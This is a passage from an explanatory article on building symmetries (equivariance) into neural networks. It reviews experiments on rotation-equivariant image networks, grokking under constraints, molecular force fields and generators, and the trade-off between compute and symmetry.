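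The misaligned model did worse than the unrestricted one in every row, so restriction alone does not explain the advantage of the correct symmetry. The statistical support is weaker than Adly's abstract implies. The confidence interval that excludes zero compares the misaligned model with the correct one, while the interval comparing the misaligned model with the unrestricted one includes zero. The table is better evidence of harm than this second interval, which measures how the ratio between the two models changes as petals are added and so would miss a constant fourfold disadvantage like the one in three of the rows.

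The misaligned model is also not fully invariant to the wrong rotations. When there are 12 petals, it averages over 12 rotations in steps of 21 degrees, and it falls short of full invariance because these rotations do not complete a cycle. The averaging cancels about 90% of the correct pattern, but the network can compensate by producing larger outputs. A model fully invariant to 21-degree rotations would also be invariant to 3-degree rotations, so it could not distinguish the petals from the gaps.

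Theory predicts that doubling the number of petals should double the correct model's advantage in data, a rate of 1. Adly's estimate is 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05 that ignores variation between runs. A smaller replication had an average rate of 0.54, and its interval, which accounts for that variation, runs from −0.63 to 1.72 and so includes zero. A further test with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to be informative. Adly chose this measure after seeing the data and calls the study exploratory. The experiment supports the direction of the effect on this task, but not a particular rate.

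### When augmentation equals architecture

The augmented model failed in every row of the table. In the replication, Adly also averaged the model's outputs over rotated copies at test time. Its accuracy was then identical to that of the correct-symmetry model after every pass through the data in all 245 comparable runs.

This result follows from the design. Adly's augmented model already averaged its outputs over the rotated copies during training, so averaging at test time as well turns it into the equivariant model. When Adly did not average at test time, the network had to be correct on single inputs, although training had only required its average output over n inputs to be correct. Its failure in that test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which requires a correct answer for each rotated copy. Adly adds that the exact match would not extend to networks whose internal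 layers are also equivariant.

### A constraint that helped addition but not permutations

A restriction can also change how long training takes to find a good solution, which the error formula does not cover. In grokking, an extreme case of slow learning, a network fits its training examples early but predicts new ones correctly only much later. Yildirim (2026) studied grokking in one-layer transformers in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*.

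One task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each model trained on 30% of the possible pairs. Yildirim's constraint rescales the running signal to length 1 before and after each part of the layer, so the signal can carry information only in its direction. It also limits the size of the output scores. The table shows the number of passes through the training data, averaged over ten runs, before the models correctly predicted the sums of new pairs.

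| Task | Ordinary transformer | Constrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 (95% accuracy) | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Combining permutations of five items | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs succeeded) | No run succeeded within 100,000 |

Transformers usually solve modular addition by representing numbers as angles on circles, and directions represent angles well. Combining permutations is different because the order matters. Swapping the first two items and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task.

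The results fit that explanation but do not prove it. The constrained models fitted the permutation training data perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the constraint excludes a good general solution or only makes it harder to find. Yildirim also used a higher learning rate for permutations, because no model had solved that task at the lower rates. Another setting might have let the constrained models generalize.

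In a separate experiment, Yildirim made attention weigh all the tokens equally, which also removed the delay on addition. The paper describes this as making the model ignore the order of its inputs, but some information about order must have survived in ordinary transformers with the same change, because they reached about 99% accuracy on permutations. A model that ignored order would have to give both orders the same answer, so it could not exceed about 53%. The information may have survived through the normalisation before attention. Designers still need to prove or test that a model has the property they intended to build in.

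### Stable but wrong

Restrictions can also make a model more repeatable. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (Turney, 1994) describes factory engineers who used decision trees to find out why a process sometimes gave low yields. New batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even when the trees were accurate. Turney defined stability as the average agreement between two models trained on separate samples from the same source. This is a form of the algorithmic stability described earlier.

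Turney argued that a stronger bias always makes a learner more stable, whether or not the bias is correct. The 12-month layer illustrates this. Two symmetric layers trained on separate samples of 10,000 examples differ by an expected squared distance of 2σ²p/n, or 0.0006, while two dense layers differ by 0.0072. The symmetric layer is 12 times as repeatable by this measure, yet its error is nearly three times as large. Agreement between retrained models is therefore evidence that estimation error is low, but not that the structural prior is true.

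However, a restriction can also make models trained on different samples disagree more. Suppose the correct label is "yes" for positive numbers and "no" for negative ones, and both are equally common. A learner that can place a threshold anywhere will put it close to zero every time, so its models will agree on almost every input. A learner that can only answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything will choose whichever label is more common in its sample, so two of its models will agree only about half the time.

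## Does built-in symmetry still help as data and compute grow?

In the 12-month example, building in a true symmetry divides the estimation error by about twelve, whether the model has 5,000 examples or 5 million. But with 5 million, the error is tiny with or without the symmetry, and a designer may prefer a simpler architecture and more data. Deep networks also take a lot of computation to train, and a built-in symmetry can slow each training step.

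### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued, in what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI history, that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but holds back the long-run progress that comes from giving general methods more computation. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, mention two developments that fit this view. Networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed features, and large language models owe much of their success to attention, a general-purpose mechanism. But they also note that the transformer has a built-in symmetry. If it gets no information about position, reordering its input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way.

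Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*. Training gradually rules out wrong functions, and a model that can express only symmetric functions has fewer to rule out, so it may need fewer training steps even when data are unlimited. By this argument, building in a correct symmetry saves computation at every scale.

### What AlphaFold 3 shows

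AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction program, had rotational equivariance built in. AlphaFold 3 (2024) omits it and learns from randomly rotated examples instead. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote its developers, who found that this symmetry was not required and left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture".

AlphaFold 3 shows that a structure predictor can be very capable without exact equivariance. Comparing it with AlphaFold 2 cannot show whether removing the symmetry improved accuracy or reduced the compute needed for training, because AlphaFold 3 also generates structures by a different method and handles many more kinds of molecule. A controlled test would train two versions, one with the symmetry and one without, on the same data for the same time, and tune each separately.

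### Quarter-turns of photographs

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, came closer to such a test. They modified the convolutional network ConvNeXt to make it equivariant to quarter-turns. Quarter-turns only move the pixels of a square image to new positions, so they cause no blurring.

The ordinary network ends with 768 numbers that describe the image. The modified one, ConvNeXt-C4, arranges them as four vectors of 192, one for each orientation, and a quarter-turn of the image moves each vector to the next orientation in the cycle. To guarantee this, the weights between two orientations depend only on the angle between them, much as in the 12-month layer, so four distinct blocks of weights are enough instead of sixteen. Other layers use a single block for all four orientations. With this sharing, ConvNeXt-C4 has 8.4 million parameters instead of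 50.3 million.

The team trained both networks on nine image datasets, with three runs each. They then repeated the comparison with networks that had first trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. The table lists the datasets from smallest (3,300 training images) to largest (262,000). The last two columns give ConvNeXt-C4's lead in percentage points.

| Dataset | ConvNeXt, from scratch | ConvNeXt-C4, from scratch | Lead from scratch | Lead after pretraining |
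|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.1% | 71.4% | +15.2 | −1.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1% | 57.0% | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| Office-Home | 54.7% | 65.8% | +11.1 | −1.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.8% | 67.8% | +13.1 | −2.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8% | 38.5% | +2.7 | −4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 75.7% | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 64.1% | 67.6% | +3.4 | −3.4 |
| Food-101 | 69.4% | 79.0% | +9.5 | −1.2 |
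| PCam (tissue slides) | 83.2% | 85.0% | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 57.3% | 67.5% | +10.26 | −2.84 |

When trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-C4 beat the ordinary network in all 27 paired runs. It also led on images from other sources. For example, after training on Oxford Pets, it led by 15.3 points on a separate collection of dog photographs. But after pretraining, the ordinary network was ahead on all nine datasets.

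In a similar comparison of two vision transformers trained from scratch, the mean lead was 10.5 points, so the advantage is not limited to convolutional networks. On the aircraft images, however, the lead was only 2.6 points, compared with 27.9 for the convolutional networks.

### Where does the advantage end?

Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line to the nine leads, with N as the number of training images:

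lead = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀(N)

On the trend line, the lead shrinks by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in data and would reach zero at about 267,000 images. That is slightly more than the largest dataset, PCam, contains. For PCam, the line predicts a lead of 0.1 points, but the measured lead was 1.8.

The estimate is also fragile because the line compares different datasets rather than different amounts of the same data. SUN397 has fewer images than Food-101, yet the lead on SUN397 was less than a third as large. Without the aircraft images, the lead shrinks by only 6.23 points per tenfold increase in images, which would put the break-even point at roughly half a million images. The downward trend is believable, but the estimate of 267,000 is too uncertain to use as a design threshold.

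The reversal after pretraining may have more to do with size than with symmetry, in which case it supports Sutton less strongly than it seems to. The two networks have the same depth and width, so ConvNeXt-C4 has only a sixth of the parameters, and extra parameters help more on a large dataset such as ImageNet. The symmetry rules out very little, because the final classifier can treat the four orientation vectors differently. If it uses only the first vector, and the layers do not mix orientations, the network reduces to an ordinary ConvNeXt a quarter as wide. A wide enough ConvNeXt-C4 could therefore do anything the ordinary network can. A fairer test at large scale would give both networks the same number of parameters or the same training time.

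The CIFAR-100 result also looks odd because pretraining lowered ConvNeXt-C4's accuracy from 75.7% to 62.5%, which suggests the fine-tuning settings suited the model badly. Excluding CIFAR-100 reduces the average deficit to 2.3 points.

### Photographs have a right way up

Rotational equivariance might help most when the images have no preferred orientation. To test this, Hölzl and colleagues measured orientation preference by training a classifier to distinguish original images from randomly rotated ones. The classifier's best possible accuracy is 50% if every orientation is equally common and 87.5% if every image is upright. The upper limit is below 100% because a quarter of the random rotations leave the image unchanged.

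The measured symmetry did not predict the lead. The aircraft images were strongly oriented, scoring 87.6%, but gave the largest lead, while the tissue slides scored 50.2% and gave the smallest. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a moderate effect, especially as the most symmetric one was also the largest. A plausible reason upright images benefit is that they contain edges and corners at every angle, so a network can reuse the same filter in four orientations.

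The classifier can then use orientation as a clue. When the team made the final description fully invariant to quarter-turns, with the same number of parameters, accuracy fell by 4.97 points on average. On SUN397, the invariant version scored 8 points below even the ordinary network, probably because knowing which way is up helps in recognising a scene. The most accurate network therefore has exactly equivariant features but no guarantee that its predictions will stay the same after a quarter-turn. Only 69% of them did, compared with 66% for the ordinary network.

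Training the ordinary network on images rotated by random quarter-turns made its predictions much more consistent (90% stayed the same) but lowered its accuracy on upright images by 7.71 percentage points. The network had to learn to classify rotated images, such as upside-down aeroplanes, that never appeared in the test.

### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues' earlier study tested whether the advantage of built-in symmetry persists when data is practically unlimited. Their networks predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects as they fell and collided, using 400,000 simulated sequences. The team compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. They trained each with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, far less than the roughly 10²⁵ used for the largest language models at the time.

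The equivariant transformer had the lower error at every budget. With C as the number of operations, the best achievable errors followed these curves:

ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

The ordinary transformer's error is 2.3 times as large at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times as large at 10¹⁹. If extrapolated, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are so uncertain that the ratio might equally well stay constant.

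The two models also differ in how they should split extra compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, the equivariant model should have 4.8 times as many parameters and train on 2.1 times as many tokens, while the ordinary model should have 2.0 times as many parameters and train on 5.1 times as many tokens. A comparison that scaled both by the ordinary model's ratios would put the equivariant model at a disadvantage.

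A second experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct examples. The equivariant model's lead was much larger when there were few examples. Randomly rotating and shifting the examples closed this gap when the ordinary model trained on each one thousands of times. When the ordinary model trained on each example only once, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still performed better with the same computation.

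Two differences may explain why augmentation did harm in the photograph study but not here. Orientation is a useful clue to what a photograph shows, whereas the laws of motion are the same in every direction. The image networks were also trained for at most 300 passes through their data.

The equivariant transformer's lead may come from how it represents data as well as from its symmetry. It stores positions, directions and motions as geometric objects, and Brehmer and colleagues note that it can represent falling and free movement with very few of these objects.

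### Equal operations, unequal times

Brehmer and colleagues estimated the number of "nominal" operations from the model's size and the number of training tokens. The ordinary transformer needs about 6 operations per parameter per token. The equivariant one needs about 61, because it applies each weight many times.

The operation count does not measure how quickly a computer can carry out the operations. The equivariant transformer splits its work into many small operations, so the graphics processor is often idle while the main processor prepares the next one. As a result, training time could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models with the same operation count.

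According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer needs about 9 times as many operations to match the error that the equivariant one reaches with 10¹⁹ operations. If the ordinary transformer performs ten times as many operations per second, it reaches that error slightly sooner.

Better code can shrink this gap. ConvNeXt-C4 needs 37% fewer operations than ConvNeXt, but at first it classified images less than half as fast. Hölzl and colleagues then merged its small multiplications into larger ones and stored some results for reuse, which made the two networks equally fast. Equivariance to three-dimensional rotations is harder to make efficient. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which equivariant models were 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code was less optimised.

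### How quickly does an ordinary network learn a symmetry?

Shen and colleagues measured how much of a model's error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotated a molecule, ran the model, and rotated its prediction back. An equivariant model gives the same result for every rotation. Suppose the true value is 1.0 and four rotations give 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3. The mean squared error is 0.045. The average prediction, 1.2, has a squared error of 0.04. The other 0.005, or 11% of the error, is the spread around that average and comes from imperfect symmetry.

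They applied this to three models trained on molecules.

| Model | Task | Share of error after 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Predicting forces on atoms | 0.1% | 0.3% or less |
| Proteína | Generating protein backbones | Up to about 2% | 0.04% to 6%, depending on the noise level |
| VoxMol | Removing noise from molecules | 2% | 5% to 10% |

The models learned the symmetry within minutes, even with few training molecules, because this was easier than learning the prediction task. In some cases, symmetry error's share of the total error later rose as the rest of the error kept falling, so a share that is small early in training may not be small in the finished model. With only 500 or 5,000 training molecules, EScAIP's symmetry error itself grew as training continued.

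EScAIP also has some symmetry built in, because all its internal layers work with quantities that rotation does not change and only its last layer can break the symmetry. Its 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show that an unrestricted network learns the symmetry of a force field that well.

Shen and colleagues propose deciding whether to build in a symmetry by weighing the error it would remove against how much it would slow training. For example, on the ordinary transformer's curve from the collision study, reducing error by 2% would take about 8% more computation, and reducing it by 10% would take about 48% more. An equivariant model that trained ten times more slowly would therefore not be worthwhile if it reduced error by only 2% or 10%. The same reasoning explains why designers routinely build in the symmetry between unordered tokens, since leaving out a transformer's position information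 provides it without slowing training.

However, the measured share probably understates what an equivariant architecture can gain. It includes only the error that averaging the finished model's predictions over all rotations would remove. A model built to be equivariant may also learn the main task better, because it learns about every orientation from each example. In the collision study, the equivariant transformer had roughly half the error of the ordinary one. If the ordinary transformer's symmetry error was as small as those in the table, averaging could have removed only a small part of that difference.

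Evidence from larger datasets of molecules and other three-dimensional shapes conflicts. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite a 2022 study in which force fields with built-in symmetry needed less data, but also recent work suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling. In their own group's experiments, models with built-in equivariance improved faster as data were added, while models trained with augmentation were sometimes more accurate when data were scarce, the reverse of the pattern in photographs. They conclude that blanket advice to always or never build in symmetry is not useful.

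### Generating molecules

A generative model applies its network many times, so small asymmetries can build up as they do in a rollout. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, tested this with VoxMol, which represents a molecule as a blurred density on a three-dimensional grid. They generated variations on 100 known molecules, starting either from a single orientation or from several. If the model respects rotational symmetry, the two sets should have the same statistics.

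| Model | Stable molecules (fixed / rotated start) | Distinct molecules (fixed / rotated start) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network, 0.5 million parameters | 41% / 41% | 95% / 95% |
| VoxMol, 111 million | 72% / 71% | 57% / 57% |
| VoxMol, 28 million | 67% / 64% | 77% / 81% |
| VoxMol, 7 million | 53% / 49% | 90% / 92% |
| VoxMol, 111 million, half the data | 75% / 70% | 46% / 53% |
| VoxMol, 111 million, no augmentation | 66% / 61% | 75% / 83% |

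Only the largest VoxMol model, trained with augmentation on all the data, was nearly equivariant across the full generation process. In a single denoising step, however, even the 7-million-parameter model was nearly equivariant, as was a full-size model trained on 1% of the data. Testing only single steps would therefore overestimate how well a small generator had learned the symmetry.

VoxMol's internal signals differed greatly between rotated copies of the same molecule, even when the outputs matched. Nowara and colleagues infer that the network learns separate, redundant ways of handling each orientation. This would use up parameters, which may explain why model size matters.

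The experiment does not show which approach generates better molecules. VoxMol generated stable molecules more often, but the equivariant network generated more varied ones and had less than a two-hundredth of the parameters. The team could not train a larger equivariant network in a reasonable time. Even the small one took 90 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with two hours for the full-size VoxMol.

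### Transformations outside the training range

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned symmetry holds for transformations larger than those in training. They trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional objects from sets of points, using small rotations, shifts or changes of scale, and then tested it with larger ones. It remained largely invariant to these. On rotations, it was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, a network with components that can correct an object's orientation.

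Attention makes rotations easy to learn because it compares points by multiplying their coordinates. For example, the points (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the dot product 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and after a quarter-turn they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is still 5. Training therefore only has to push the attention weights towards this ordinary dot product. In the trained transformers, attention stayed almost the same when the object was rotated.

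Combinations of rotations and shifts needed more augmentation than either alone. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching, needed far more still, and the transformer never learned them as well. Success with rotations therefore doesn't show that augmentation can teach other symmetries. The test also used the same ten kinds of object throughout, so it doesn't show that a learned symmetry carries over to new kinds.

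### Turning the input to a standard orientation

A program can get exact equivariance from an ordinary network by rotating each input to a standard orientation, running the network, and rotating the answer back. Suppose that, for flat molecules, the program always turns the atom furthest from the centre to point right. Two rotated copies of a molecule then look identical to the network. In symbols, if R is the rotation that the program chooses for the input x, it chooses RQᵀ for the rotated input Qx, and

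(RQᵀ)(Qx) = Rx

This holds for any network parameters, but the chosen orientation can jump. Suppose one atom is 1.00 units to the right of the centre and another is 1.01 units above it. The upper atom is furthest, so the program rotates the structure to put that atom on the right. If the upper atom moves inwards by 0.02, the other atom becomes the furthest, and the standard orientation changes by 90 degrees. The network then receives a very different input, and its prediction can jump. In a molecular simulation, a jump in the predicted energy would break energy conservation, as the limit of 20 neighbours did in Orb-v3.

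Better rules for choosing an orientation cannot remove the jumps entirely, because no continuous choice exists for all inputs, according to proofs cited by Lippmann and Hamprecht. A program can soften the jumps by averaging over several candidate orientations and giving little weight to any that is about to switch. It can also choose a separate orientation for each atom based on that atom's neighbours, which helps the network recognise the same chemical group in different positions within one molecule.

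### Relaxing one layer at a time

EScAIP takes another compromise approach, enforcing the symmetry in most layers and relaxing it in the rest. For each neighbour of an atom, it computes a strength and multiplies it by the direction to that neighbour. An exactly equivariant version would use the same strength for all three coordinates, but EScAIP learns separate weights for each. Suppose the strengths are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for x, y and z. A neighbour one unit away along the x-axis then exerts a force of 1.0. If the molecule turns so that the neighbour lies along the y-axis, the force becomes 1.1.

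Shen and colleagues prove that the symmetry error of such a layer grows with the square of the differences between the three sets of weights. If the rest of the model stays fixed, halving the differences divides the error by four. A designer can therefore control the error by penalising these differences. Replacing all three sets by their average after training would make EScAIP exactly equivariant, but would reduce accuracy if the differences were large.

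Relaxing a symmetry constraint can help even when the symmetry is true. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which relaxed networks were easier to train than exactly equivariant ones and more accurate at modelling fluids and sharpening images. In the linear theory of Mohammad and colleagues, weakening a symmetry by an arbitrary amount was never the best choice. That theory cannot explain these gains because it assumes that training always finds the best fit, which is often untrue for deep networks.

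### Data, time and the need for exactness

Hölzl and colleagues recommend exact equivariance when there are fewer than 100,000 labelled training images. Their results support this only for networks trained from scratch. After pretraining, the ordinary network outperformed the equivariant one even on the dataset with 3,300 images. Pretrained networks for everyday photographs are easy to obtain, so the recommendation matters mainly for data less similar to ImageNet, such as medical scans or measurements from an unusual instrument.

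When data are plentiful, the choice between equivariant and non-equivariant models depends mostly on training time, and it can change as equivariant code improves. A team can decide for its own task by training both kinds of model at two or three budgets of training hours and checking whether the performance gap narrows as the budget grows.

A network that learns a symmetry from data is not guaranteed to obey it exactly, however much data or compute it is given. Nowara and colleagues trained VoxMol to predict how far a molecule's shape is from a sphere, which rotation does not change. With augmentation, its predictions for rotated copies of a molecule still differed by 0.021 on average, less than half its typical error of 0.054. That difference is harmless in a rough screening of candidate drugs, but not in a program that must give the same molecule the same score every time. Such a program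 needs an invariant architecture or must put each molecule in a standard orientation first. If only a few rotations matter, it can instead average the network's predictions over all of them, which takes four times as long for quarter-turns of an image.
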